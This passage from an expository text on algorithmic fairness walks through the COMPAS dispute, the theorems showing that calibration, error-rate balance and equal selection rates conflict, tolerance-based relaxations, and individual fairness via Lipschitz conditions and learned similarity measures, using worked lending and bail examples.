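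Scores with a few steps, such as the ten-step COMPAS score, have a milder version of the problem. When true risks are rounded into steps, the same step can correspond to slightly different risks in two groups, but Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the discrepancy cannot exceed one step. Rounding therefore cannot explain the two-step difference between women and men.

*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) shows that, for some calibrated scores, setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise either the positive or the negative predictive values, but generally not both. The paper proposes letting the rule defer some cases to another decision-maker. One version defers people until those who remain have the same distribution of scores in every group. Any common threshold then gives the groups equal predictive values and error rates.

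In the three-valued example, the lender would decide on 610 people in each group and defer 390. All 390 deferred applicants in group a have a 90% chance of repaying, so the lender would be deferring most of its best applicants in that group. Someone would still have to decide on the deferred applicants in both groups, and the equality does not extend to those decisions.

*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) gives a method for finding the best rule that equalises both predictive values without deferring anyone. The rule uses each person's score and group, and decides some cases by lottery. The analysis starts from the identity that a group's base rate is μp + (1 − μ)q, where μ is the group's selection rate, p is the share of repayers among those accepted and q is the share among those refused. When p and q are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's equation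 from the other's shows that the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates divided by p − q. Since p − q is less than 1 for any imperfect rule, the gap in selection rates is larger than the gap in base rates.

Equalising both predictive values can greatly change who gets a loan. Suppose the lender in the original loan example wants to do this using only its existing verdicts and each applicant's group. In group a, it could accept the 560 people it already accepts and 352 of the 440 it now refuses, chosen by lottery, for a total of 912. In group b, it would accept only 76 of the 380 it now accepts, also by lottery. In both groups, 63% of the accepted applicants would then repay, as would 27% of the refused applicants if they got loans. Every other rule that uses only this information, equalises both values and accepts better risks than it refuses also accepts more than 90% of group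 a and less than 9% of group b. Few people would call that fair, which is a strong reason to require sufficiency of scores and not of the decisions based on them.

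## Why the three criteria conflict

In 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported in *Machine Bias* that the COMPAS risk score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, denied this. The two sides used different definitions of fairness, and each side's claim was largely right under its own definition.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the underlying counts. Reporters obtained the scores of people charged in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked who had a new arrest within two years. They treated scores of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of re-arrest. A false positive is therefore a person who scored 5 or more but had no new arrest in that time.

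| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (re-arrested within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Negative predictive value | 65% | 71% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among defendants who were not re-arrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing in both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received it were re-arrested. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended COMPAS in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by checking its calibration at each score.

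Black defendants with a higher-risk rating were re-arrested slightly more often than white defendants with the same rating, which means the rating's positive predictive value was slightly higher for Black defendants. By Northpointe's standard, the score was, if anything, lenient towards them. Northpointe's case is weaker for the low-risk rating, where 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants were re-arrested.

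Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found unequal error rates across the whole range of thresholds, so raising ProPublica's threshold, which some critics thought was too low, would not have equalized them. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as high, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk.

Chouldechova also shows how unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment. Suppose a judge gives the longest permitted sentence to everyone with a higher-risk rating and the shortest to everyone else, and the two sentences differ by 12 months. Among people who would not be re-arrested, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants, which is 12 months times the gap of about 21 percentage points in false positive rates.

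### Error rates and predictive values

Northpointe could not have satisfied both sides by adjusting the score, because error rates, predictive values and base rates are linked by arithmetic. In a group with base rate p, true positives make up TPR × p of the group and false positives make up FPR × (1 − p), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the true positives' share of the two:

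PPV = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p))

In the loan example, the formula gives a predictive value of 86% in group a and 63% in group b. To raise group b's value to 86% while still accepting 240 of its 300 repayers, the lender must cut the number of defaulters it accepts from 140 to 40. This lowers group b's false positive rate from 20% to 5.7%, so the two groups have equal predictive values but different error rates.

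The lender could instead lower group a's predictive value to 63% by accepting 280 of the group's 400 defaulters rather than 80. This would raise group a's false positive rate to 70%.

To see that no rule avoids the problem, divide the true positives by the false positives:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p)

If the groups have the same error rates, TPR/FPR is the same for both. The left side can then be equal for both groups only if p/(1 − p) is also equal, which requires equal base rates. The proof assumes that the rule accepts some repayers and some defaulters.

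Equal error rates and equal positive predictive values are compatible when there are no false positives. A lender who accepts 80% of repayers and no defaulters has a positive predictive value of 100% in both groups, whatever their base rates. This rule still violates sufficiency, because 77% of the people the lender refuses in group a would default, compared with 92% in group b.

Barocas and colleagues state that separation and full sufficiency conflict for any decision rule with a false positive rate above zero. They overlook an exception, a rule that accepts every defaulter and rejects every repayer. This rule satisfies both criteria, but only because reversing its decisions would make them all correct.

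Chouldechova's theorem is the same equation solved for the false positive rate, with FNR for the false negative rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This makes it possible to estimate how much of ProPublica's finding follows from the base rates. Suppose COMPAS had a positive predictive value of 61% and a false negative rate of 37% in both groups, which are the values ProPublica found for all defendants together. The false positive rates would still have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a gap of 16 percentage points instead of 21. If both groups had instead had the overall false positive and false negative rates, the positive predictive values would have been 67% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants.

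### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's theorem is about decisions made at a single threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves. Its three conditions are calibration by group, balance for the positive class, and balance for the negative class, where balance means that members of the class have the same average score in each group.

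The proof takes three steps.

1. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p, because a fraction r of the people with each score r have the positive outcome.
2. Let x be the average score of people with the negative outcome and y that of people with the positive outcome. By balance, x and y are the same in both groups. The average score in each group is therefore (1 − p)x + py, and by step 1 this equals p.
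3. Rearranging gives x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). If the base rates differ, one pair of values can satisfy this equation in both groups only when y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone with the positive outcome then has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

In the loan example, p/(1 − p) is 1.5 in group a and 0.43 in group b. If repayers have an average score of 0.8 in both groups, calibration requires defaulters to average 0.30 in group a but only 0.09 in group b.

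The proof makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so it also applies to a judge's private estimates. It holds even if the scores use group membership. Better software or more data can bring scores closer to perfect prediction, but at least one of the three conditions must fail whenever prediction is imperfect and base rates differ between groups.

| | Chouldechova | Kleinberg and colleagues |
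|---|---|---|
| Applies to | A decision at one threshold | A score |
| Condition from the sufficiency family | Equal positive predictive values | Calibration by group |
| Condition from the separation family | Equal true and false positive rates | Equal average scores among people with the same outcome |
| Exceptions | Equal base rates, or no false positives | Equal base rates, or perfect prediction |

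Both theorems are needed because a calibrated score can still lead to decisions with unequal predictive values, and a balanced score can still lead to decisions with unequal error rates.

Matsui Smola and Smola extend the second theorem to scores that satisfy sufficiency but are not calibrated, such as letter grades. Relabelling such a score calibrates it by group and preserves separation, so the same proof applies. When base rates differ, a score can therefore satisfy both separation and sufficiency only if it reveals everyone's outcome.

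### Independence and the other two criteria

Independence and sufficiency conflict whenever base rates differ. Sufficiency requires the outcome frequency at each score to be the same in both groups. A group's base rate is the average of these frequencies, weighted by the share of its members with each score. Independence requires both groups to have the same distribution of scores, so the weights are the same too. If both criteria hold, the base rates must therefore be equal.

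For example, suppose a lender accepts 47% of each group, and in both groups 80% of the accepted applicants and 20% of the refused ones would repay. The base rate in both groups must then be 0.47 × 80% + 0.53 × 20%, or about 48%, so these figures are impossible if 60% of one group and 30% of the other would repay. Even a perfect predictor could not satisfy both independence and sufficiency for those two groups, because it would accept 60% of one and 30% of the other, which violates independence.

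Independence and separation conflict under two more assumptions: the outcome has only two values, and the score carries some information about it. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. When the error rates are equal across groups, subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives:

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

In the loan example this is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the gap between selection rates of 56% and 38%. The gap disappears only if TPR = FPR, meaning the lender accepts repayers and defaulters at the same rate. The same argument applies to a score at every threshold. If TPR = FPR at all of them, repayers and defaulters have the same distribution of scores, so the score does not help predict repayment.

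The equation also shows that the conflict can be mild. In the COMPAS data, the two groups' base rates differ by 12 points. A rule with equal error rates for both groups and a TPR − FPR of 0.28, about what COMPAS achieves, would select them at rates only 3.4 points apart.

In 1971, Darlington used correlation formulas to show that such criteria are incompatible except in degenerate cases. Barocas and colleagues describe their two results about independence as new to their book, and credit the proof for independence and separation to Shira Mitchell and Jackie Shadlen. In 2016, Kleinberg and colleagues noted weaker versions that compare only the groups' average scores.

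### When the criteria are compatible

The proofs leave several exceptions.

| Situation | Independence and separation | Independence and sufficiency | Separation and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal base rates | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| Unequal base rates, perfect prediction | Conflict | Conflict | Compatible |
| Unequal base rates, uninformative score | Compatible | Conflict | Conflict |
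| Unequal outcome shares, three or more outcomes | Sometimes compatible | Conflict | Sometimes compatible |

Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three criteria but do not guarantee it. A lender can then satisfy them by giving everyone the same score, but that score is useless, and a more informative one may not satisfy all three. In the earlier example, the judge had detailed information only about Black defendants. The base rates were equal and the scores were calibrated, yet only Black defendants were detained.

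Perfect prediction is rare for loans and crime. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that even where a perfect rule exists, a model trained on limited data can perform unequally across groups.

The exception for three outcomes is less obvious. Suppose a lender accepts 20% of borrowers who default, 50% of those who pay late and 80% of those who pay on time. These rates are the same in both groups, so separation holds.

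| | Default | Pay late | Pay on time | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loan | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | |
| Share of the first group | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.04 + 0.30 + 0.16 = 50% |
| Share of the second group | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.32 = 50% |

Independence also holds, even though the decision is informative and the groups have different outcomes. The second group has a larger share of defaulters, which lowers its selection rate, and a larger share of people who pay on time, which raises it by the same amount. This cannot happen with two outcomes, because a larger share of defaulters means a smaller share of repayers.

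The exception depends on how the lender records outcomes. If it counts late and punctual payers together as repayers, the base rates are 80% and 60%, and the lender accepts 57.5% of repayers in the first group and 70% in the second. Separation then fails, although no loan decision has changed. The exact cancellation is also a coincidence that would be rare in real data.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives an example in which separation and sufficiency both hold. In lending terms, the outcome is the fraction of the loan that a borrower repays, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score is 0.25 for borrowers who repay less than half and 0.75 for those who repay more. One group makes up 10% of borrowers with the lower score and 90% of those with the higher score, but among borrowers with the same score, group membership is unrelated to how much they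 repay.

A score of 0.75 then means the same thing in both groups, and two people who would repay the same fraction always have the same score. The score is still far from perfect, because it is the same for someone who repays 55% and someone who repays everything. The example works because the score perfectly predicts the one thing on which the groups differ, so the example is close to the exception for perfect prediction.

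Elzayn and Goldin also give two conditions under which the conflict returns. One is that a group's share of borrowers consistently rises or consistently falls as the outcome increases. The other is that average scores never rise faster than the outcome. Their example violates the second condition because the score jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at the midpoint.

### The accounting identity

The theorems establish that some violation is unavoidable, but not how large it must be. Elzayn and Goldin answer this with an equation for any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is:

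miscalibration + error imbalance = mean squared error × [P(A = a | Y = 1) − P(A = a | Y = 0)]

They call the right side the total unfairness budget. Mean squared error is the average of (R − Y)², so a more accurate score has a smaller budget. The term in brackets is group a's share of the people with the positive outcome minus its share of the people with the negative outcome. It is zero when base rates are equal.

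Both terms on the left are weighted sums. The miscalibration term compares the groups' outcome frequencies at each score, and the error imbalance term compares their average scores at each outcome. In both sums, the weight is the share of the population with that score or outcome, multiplied by each group's share of those people.

We can apply the identity to the loan example by treating the decision as a score equal to the share of applicants who would repay, which is 0.77 among those accepted and 0.17 among those refused. The mean squared error of this score is 0.159. Group a makes up 600 of the 900 repayers and 400 of the 1,100 defaulters, and the difference between these shares is 0.303. The budget is therefore 0.159 × 0.303 = 0.048.

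The lender's error rates are equal, so error imbalance is zero and the whole budget must be miscalibration. A direct calculation confirms this.

| | Repay in group a | Repay in group b | Difference | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 85.7% | 63.2% | 0.226 | 0.113 | 0.0255 |
| Refused | 27.3% | 9.7% | 0.176 | 0.129 | 0.0226 |

The products add up to 0.048. The lender can remove the miscalibration by also using each applicant's group in the score, but the score then violates another of the criteria instead.

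| Score based on | Mean squared error | Budget | Miscalibration | Error imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 0.159 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0 |
| Decision and group | 0.149 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.045 |

The second budget is slightly smaller because the second score is more accurate.

The proof uses covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities vary together. Code group a as 1 and group b as 0.

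1. Miscalibration equals the covariance of group and outcome minus the covariance of group and score. For the score based on the decision only, this is 0.075 − 0.027 = 0.048.
2. Error imbalance equals the covariance of group and score minus the part of it that the outcome explains. Here, the outcome explains all 0.027, so the imbalance is zero.
3. Adding the two equations cancels the covariance of group and score. For a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated overall, what remains equals the mean squared error times the difference in group shares.

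Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem follows because, if miscalibration and both kinds of imbalance are zero, the budget must also be zero, and a zero budget requires either perfect prediction or equal base rates.

The identity also clarifies the COMPAS dispute. If we treat ProPublica's two ratings as a score, the budget is 0.026, of which 44% is miscalibration and 56% is error imbalance. Much of the miscalibration comes from the low-risk rating, which neither side emphasised. The full ten-step score may divide the budget differently, because each of the two ratings groups together people with different scores.

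Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on the COMPAS data with four kinds of model, adding features to make the predictions more accurate. The total violation fell along with the mean squared error, as the equation implies. They then tried standard methods for making models fairer, which tended to reduce one violation while increasing another, and the loss of accuracy raised the total violation. For instance, as they increased the penalty on a model for unequal average scores, the imbalance shrank but miscalibration grew.

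Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements. This is true of the total, but a smaller total does not guarantee smaller violations. The terms can be positive or negative, so a score that favours group a among repayers and group b among defaulters may have a total near zero while treating people in both groups unequally. Because of the weights, harm to small groups also has little effect on the total. If a group makes up 1% of the people with a given score, even severe miscalibration of that group's scores at that value adds almost nothing.

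### Small tolerances

Relaxing the requirement of exact equality can avoid the conflict. Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that practitioners are usually content if rates differ between groups by a few percentage points. The fairness region is their term for the set of error rates that meet every requirement within such a margin. A lender can use the base rates and the margin to work out whether this region is empty before training a model.

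Bell and colleagues find that when base rates differ moderately, allowing even a small margin of difference between groups admits many models with nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values. Their experiments on five real datasets confirmed this. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that a score can almost satisfy their three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups have almost equal base rates. The two results are compatible because "almost" in the theorem has a precise meaning only as the margin shrinks towards zero, and a margin of 5 percentage points can still allow scores that are well short of perfect for groups with moderately different base rates.

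The loan example shows how much depends on the base rates. Suppose the lender keeps its present rule for group a, with error rates of 20%, and allows gaps of up to 5 points between the groups. To bring group b's positive predictive value as close as possible to group a's 86%, it would accept 85% of group b's repayers and 15% of its defaulters. Group b's predictive value would then be 71%, which is 15 points below group a's. With a margin of 10 points, the lender could accept 90% and 10%, and the predictive value would be 79%, which is within the margin. But the lender would have to predict repayment in group b much better than it does now, and the available data may not allow that.

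Matsui Smola and Smola prove a simple limit for independence and separation. For a yes-or-no decision, TPR − FPR in each group can be at most the sum of the gap in selection rates and the larger gap in error rates, divided by the gap in base rates. If both allowed gaps are 5 points, the limit in the loan example is 10/30, or 0.33, well below the present rule's 0.6. With the COMPAS base rates, the limit is 10/12, or 0.83, and COMPAS predicts too weakly to reach it. Allowing small gaps therefore helps most when the groups already have similar base rates or the predictions are poor.

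Bell and colleagues also find that a lender with few loans to give can have more feasible models to choose from. Part of the reason may be that scarcity keeps true and false positive rates low, so the gaps between groups are small. Suppose a lender can make only 33 loans and chooses 30 repayers from group a and 3 from group b. The true positive rates are 5% and 1%, both false positive rates are zero and both positive predictive values are 100%. Every gap is within 5 percentage points, yet a repayer in group a is five times as likely to get a loan. Differences in selection rates have the same problem. A margin on the ratio instead of the difference would rule out this disparity.

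A small gap can still affect many people. Among the 1,795 Black defendants in ProPublica's data who were not arrested again, a gap of 5 percentage points is about 90 people.

Bell and colleagues begin with a variant of the theorem that replaces predictive value with accuracy, and they treat exact equality as impossible in this variant too, apart from the usual exceptions. The loan example is a counterexample, because its false positive rate, false negative rate and accuracy are the same in both groups despite base rates of 60% and 30%. Both error rates are 20%, so accuracy is 80% at any base rate.

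### Calibrated scores with equal error rates for decisions

Another way to avoid the conflict is to require calibration of the score but equal error rates of the decisions based on it, as Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) do in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*. Neither theorem rules out this combination, because Chouldechova's concerns only the decision and Kleinberg and colleagues' concerns only the score.

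The loan example shows that a score calibrated by group can produce decisions with equal error rates. The score is based on the original decision and the applicant's group, and its values are 86%, 63%, 27% and 10%. A lender who accepts everyone above 50% makes exactly the original decisions, which have equal error rates. The lender doesn't need to look at anyone's group when applying the threshold.

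Whether the method works depends on the threshold. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that a decision rule can come from a calibrated score with threshold t if and only if, in every group, at least a fraction t of the accepted people have the positive outcome and less than a fraction t of the refused people do. The original loan rule meets this condition for thresholds above 27% and up to 63%. At the two-thirds threshold used in the earlier examples, a lender who sees these scores will refuse everyone in group b.

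With better information, a threshold of two thirds is possible. The three-valued score in the section on separation led to an equalised-odds rule that accepts 48% of repayers and 8% of defaulters in both groups. The lender's score provider can replace that score with the following one.

| | Accepted, group a | Refused, group a | Accepted, group b | Refused, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 320 | 680 | 200 | 800 |
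| Share who would repay, used as the score | 90% | 46% | 72% | 20% |

The new score is calibrated by group. A profit-maximising lender who sees only this score will accept everyone who scores above two thirds, unintentionally equalising the error rates.

The new scores contain less information than the original ones. The 680 refused applicants in group a include 180 who have a 90% chance of repaying but whose new score is 46%. The ZIP code lender hid good applicants in the same way. The purpose here is to help group b, but an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying has the same complaint in either case. A lender who could still see the original scores would also have a reason to ignore the new ones.

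If a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, even the three-valued score is not informative enough, and the only compatible rule is to refuse everyone. Reich and Vijaykumar show that more informative features can only make the two criteria easier to combine. Applied to COMPAS, their method could eliminate the differences in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. When they applied it to lending, creditworthy applicants had a better chance of getting a loan and the lender made a higher profit than when sensitive features were left out.

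The predictive values of the decisions remain unequal, as Chouldechova's theorem requires. In the table, 90% of accepted applicants in group a repay, compared with 72% in group b. Even though the underlying score is calibrated, these decisions will not satisfy someone who believes that accepted applicants should be equally likely to repay in every group.

### People who respond to the rule

All of these results take the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) instead assumes that people take into account how an institution will classify them when they decide how to behave. The institution could then make the base rates equal, which would remove the conflict.

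Suppose a tax authority audits people who seem likely to have cheated and clears the rest. In each of two groups, it clears 80% of honest taxpayers and 20% of cheats, so honesty raises a person's chance of avoiding an audit by 60 percentage points. If avoiding an audit is worth r, a taxpayer will be honest when the personal cost of honesty is at most 0.6 × r. Suppose also that these costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, averaging 0 in the first group and 1 in the second.

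| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Honest taxpayers when r = 1 for everyone | 73% | 34% |
| Honest people among those cleared | 91% | 68% |
| Value of r needed for 73% to be honest | 1 | 2.67 |

With the higher value of r in the second group, the two groups have equal base rates, error rates and predictive values. Penn and Patty prove that an institution that can adjust these stakes separately for each group can always achieve this without discouraging honesty in either group.

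The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for different groups. In the example, an audit has to be 2.67 times as bad, relative to being cleared, for people who already find honesty harder. The institution could achieve this by rewarding honest taxpayers in the second group or fining cheats in that group more heavily. The two policies are mathematically equivalent, because only the difference between being audited and being cleared affects a taxpayer's choice, but few people would think them equally fair.

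Unequal stakes are not always necessary, because if the two groups' cost distributions cross at a positive cost, some common value of r makes the same share of each group honest. But when honesty is systematically more costly in one group, as in the example, no informative rule with equal error rates and equal stakes can also equalise the predictive values.

The model suits tax compliance or benefit claims, where people choose how to behave before the institution judges them. Penn and Patty exclude fixed characteristics and past events, such as a medical diagnosis or a criminal record, from the model. The model fits lending and bail less well, because a borrower repays or a defendant reoffends only after the decision, and the decision can change what they do.

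## Individual fairness: treating similar people alike

Independence, separation and sufficiency all compare averages, so a lender can satisfy any of them and still treat a particular person badly. As Ilvento (2019) points out in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, a group criterion assures someone who is treated poorly only that somebody in another group was also treated poorly, or that somebody in the same group was treated well. Individual fairness is based on the view that decision-makers owe fairness to each person, so it requires them to treat people alike when they are similar in the ways that matter for the decision.

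Violations of individual fairness are also easier to demonstrate. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of an individual criterion should produce finite evidence. For example, two similar applicants with very different chances of a loan are enough to show a violation, though two cases are too few to establish a group's error rate.

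### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork and colleagues turned this principle into a formula, which must hold for every pair of people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of probabilities the rule gives to the possible decisions about x, such as a 70% chance of a loan and a 30% chance of refusal. The similarity measure, d, runs from 0 for people who are equivalent for the task to 1 for people who are entirely different. It depends on the task, since two people can be alike as borrowers but very different as surgeons. D measures how differently the rule treats the two people. The condition is named after Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their input.

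The usual choice for D is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, where P(a) and Q(a) are the two people's probabilities of receiving decision a, and the sum covers all possible decisions. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the difference between their chances of a yes, so the distance between 2% and 1% is the same as between 51% and 50%. Dwork and colleagues also consider the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities, which is 0.69 for 2% and 1% but only 0.02 for 51% and 50%. The examples below use total variation.

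The condition limits how differently a lender may treat two people, but does not determine which of them should be treated better. A rule that gives everyone the same chance always satisfies it, and a rule that favours bad borrowers can satisfy it too. Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker choose whom to favour, because one advertiser may want customers with good credit and another may have a product for people with poor credit.

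### Two applicants near a cut-off

Suppose the costs are the same as in the section on separation, so the lender's threshold is again two thirds. One applicant has a 68% chance of repaying and another has a 65% chance. If the similarity measure is the difference between people's chances of repaying, the distance between these two is 0.03.

With this threshold, the lender accepts one applicant with probability 1 and the other with probability 0. The difference in treatment is 1, far above the permitted 0.03. Moving the threshold creates the same problem for another pair. If there are applicants at every percentage point, a lender who never uses chance must accept all of them or none, because each applicant must get the same answer as the next.

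A lottery solves this by letting the chance of a loan rise gradually. The lender could give the two applicants chances of 68% and 65%. The scale of the distance measure determines how gradual the rise must be. If a regulator multiplied all the distances by ten, up to a maximum of 1, the lender could refuse everyone below 62%, accept everyone above 72% and use a lottery only in between.

The lottery makes the applicants' chances similar, but not their results. If the lender draws separately for each applicant, there is a 21% chance that the weaker one gets a loan and the stronger one does not. The stronger applicant may well find this less fair than a threshold. A threshold also has the advantage of being predictable. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a strict rule of treating like cases alike would forbid a minimum driving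 age.

*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) describes how some researchers relax the condition by applying it only to similar people. This still limits how differently two dissimilar people can be treated if a chain of similar people connects them. For example, if the predictions for neighboring applicants in a chain of eleven can differ by at most 5 percentage points, the predictions for the first and last can differ by at most 50.

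### The linear programme

Many rules satisfy the condition, and Dwork and colleagues choose the one that is most useful to the decision-maker. In lending, the unknowns are each applicant's chance of a loan, mᵢ. The lender maximises the sum of mᵢ times the expected profit from applicant i, subject to two constraints:

- Every mᵢ lies between 0 and 1.
- For every pair, mᵢ − mⱼ and mⱼ − mᵢ are both at most d(i, j).

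The unknowns are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added up, so this is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. It can still be large, since 2,000 applicants form almost two million pairs.

The three-valued score from the section on separation gives a small example. Two applicants with the same score are at distance 0, so they must have the same chance of acceptance whatever their groups. This leaves three unknown chances, one for each score.

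| Chance of repaying | Applicants | Expected profit per loan, in repaid loans | Chance of a loan with a threshold | Chance of a loan under the best fair rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 610 | 0.7 | 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 530 | −0.5 | 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 860 | −1.7 | 0% | 0% |

The lender loses money on applicants in the middle row but still lends to 40% of them. Each extra percentage point of lending to them costs as much as 2.65 repaid loans earn, but it allows an extra point for the best applicants, which earns as much as 4.27 repaid loans. Extending this to the bottom row would cost too much. The lender's total profit equals the earnings from 236 repaid loans, compared with 427 under the threshold rule.

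### When similar treatment leads to equal selection rates

The fair rule in this example accepts 50% of group a and 20% of group b. This gap of 30 percentage points is smaller than the 39-point gap under the threshold, but it is still large because more people in group a have high scores.

Dwork and colleagues show that the largest gap in selection rates a rule can have while satisfying the condition depends on the earthmover distance between the groups. If each group is a pile of earth spread over the different kinds of applicant, the earthmover distance is the smallest average distance the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other. When d is a true metric (direct distances are never longer than detours) and never exceeds 1, the largest gap equals the earthmover distance.

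In the example, turning group a into group b means lowering the average chance of repaying from 60% to 30%, so the earth must travel at least 0.3 on average. It need not travel further, so the earthmover distance is 0.3 and the lender's rule has the largest gap the condition allows. If group b instead had 480 people with a 90% chance, 260 with 50% and 260 with 10%, it would be almost the same as group a. The earthmover distance would then be 0.012, and no rule satisfying the condition could have a gap above 1.2 percentage points.

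Individual fairness therefore implies nearly equal selection rates when the groups are distributed in nearly the same way under the measure. When the groups are far apart, individual fairness and equal selection rates can conflict badly. If the lender in the original example must meet both requirements, it loses money if it makes any loans, so its best option is to refuse everyone.

Without equal selection rates, a rule that treats similar people alike can still be used to exclude a minority. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority that makes up 10% of the population. The similarity measure divides everyone into people with high and low credit, and 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority have low credit. A hostile company could show everyone with low credit an advertisement designed to drive them away. It would lose most of its minority customers but only a small share of the others,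 while treating similar people identically.

### Finding a similarity measure

Dwork and colleagues want the similarity measure to be public and open to revision. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. Fifteen years later, there is still no agreed way to produce one. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) calls defining and agreeing on a measure "a central open problem".

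One approach is to learn the measure from human judgments. People find it easier to say whether applicant A is more like B or C than to put a number on how far apart two applicants are. Ilvento uses many comparison questions to rank everyone by distance from one reference person, then a few numerical questions to turn the ranking into distances. The estimated distance between two people is the difference between their distances from the reference person. Apart from a small rounding error, this estimate is never too large, but it can be too small, because two people equally far from the reference person may be quite unlike each other. An underestimate is safe because it only makes the fairness condition stricter. Using several reference people reduces the underestimation.

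Ilvento's main results assume that the judge has no explicit bias and is perfectly consistent, and that multiple judges all agree. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) also learns from three-way comparisons, but uses a statistical model of how people answer them. Such methods can handle random mistakes, but not disagreement about what ought to count.

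Experiments suggest that this disagreement is considerable. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, asked 20 Americans who had served on juries to assess 200 defendants. Some participants would have denied bail to every defendant they considered extremely likely to reoffend, while one would have granted it to 76.5% of such defendants. Similarity measures learned from the participants' risk ratings predicted which defendants they would rate more alike much better than simple distances between features did, but predicted the ratings themselves only slightly better. These measures also treat people as similar when they seem equally risky, so they can reproduce the mistakes of the participants, whose predictions were right only 62.4% of the time.

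In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) use people's judgments instead of a similarity measure. They show participants pairs of individuals and ask whether both should be treated the same, one should be treated at least as well as the other, or neither is required. An algorithm then looks for the most accurate model that mostly respects the answers. The 43 participants had very different ideas of fairness, though a small fraction of their answers caused most of the conflict with accuracy.

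People may not accept the principle even in the cases it was designed for. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, showed 234 people pairs of defendants with very similar criminal records, one rated low-risk and the other high-risk. Participants called this fair in 54% to 58% of their answers. Some may have thought that a small difference, such as one conviction or two, justified different ratings. Showing the defendants' race, sex or age made no significant difference to the answers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a similarity measure should include age and sex but not race, but they base this on participants' written comments and legal arguments, not on their fairness judgments.

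In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) separates the question of who is similar from the question of how large a difference in scores is acceptable. For each of two groups of defendants, ten annotators judged who was similar, and they agreed only moderately (0.55 and 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). In another study, 30 Black and 30 white respondents judged differences in risk scores between similar defendants. The typical Black respondent accepted a difference of up to about 4 percentage points and the typical white respondent up to about 6, but the samples were too small to establish that the two populations differ.

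Shah also shows why the condition should apply to decisions and not just to scores. Moving every score 90% of the way to 0.5 reduced the measured violations from 0.22 to zero. But every decision at a threshold of 0.5 stayed the same because no score crossed the threshold. For example, a score of 0.6 became 0.51, and a score of 0.4 became 0.49.

### Is similar treatment enough?

Fleisher argues that individual fairness cannot serve as the definition of fairness. A university that rejects every applicant treats similar people alike, and so does a court that raises everyone's risk score for no reason, but the people affected could rightly complain.

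One reply is that these cases are unjust but not unfair. Jung and colleagues recall a remark attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser that the police had treated him unjustly by hitting him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they were hitting everyone else too. Fleisher thinks a rejected applicant could aptly call the university unfair. He adds that even if the reply is right, a criterion that permits such plainly wrong decisions does not deserve priority over the others.

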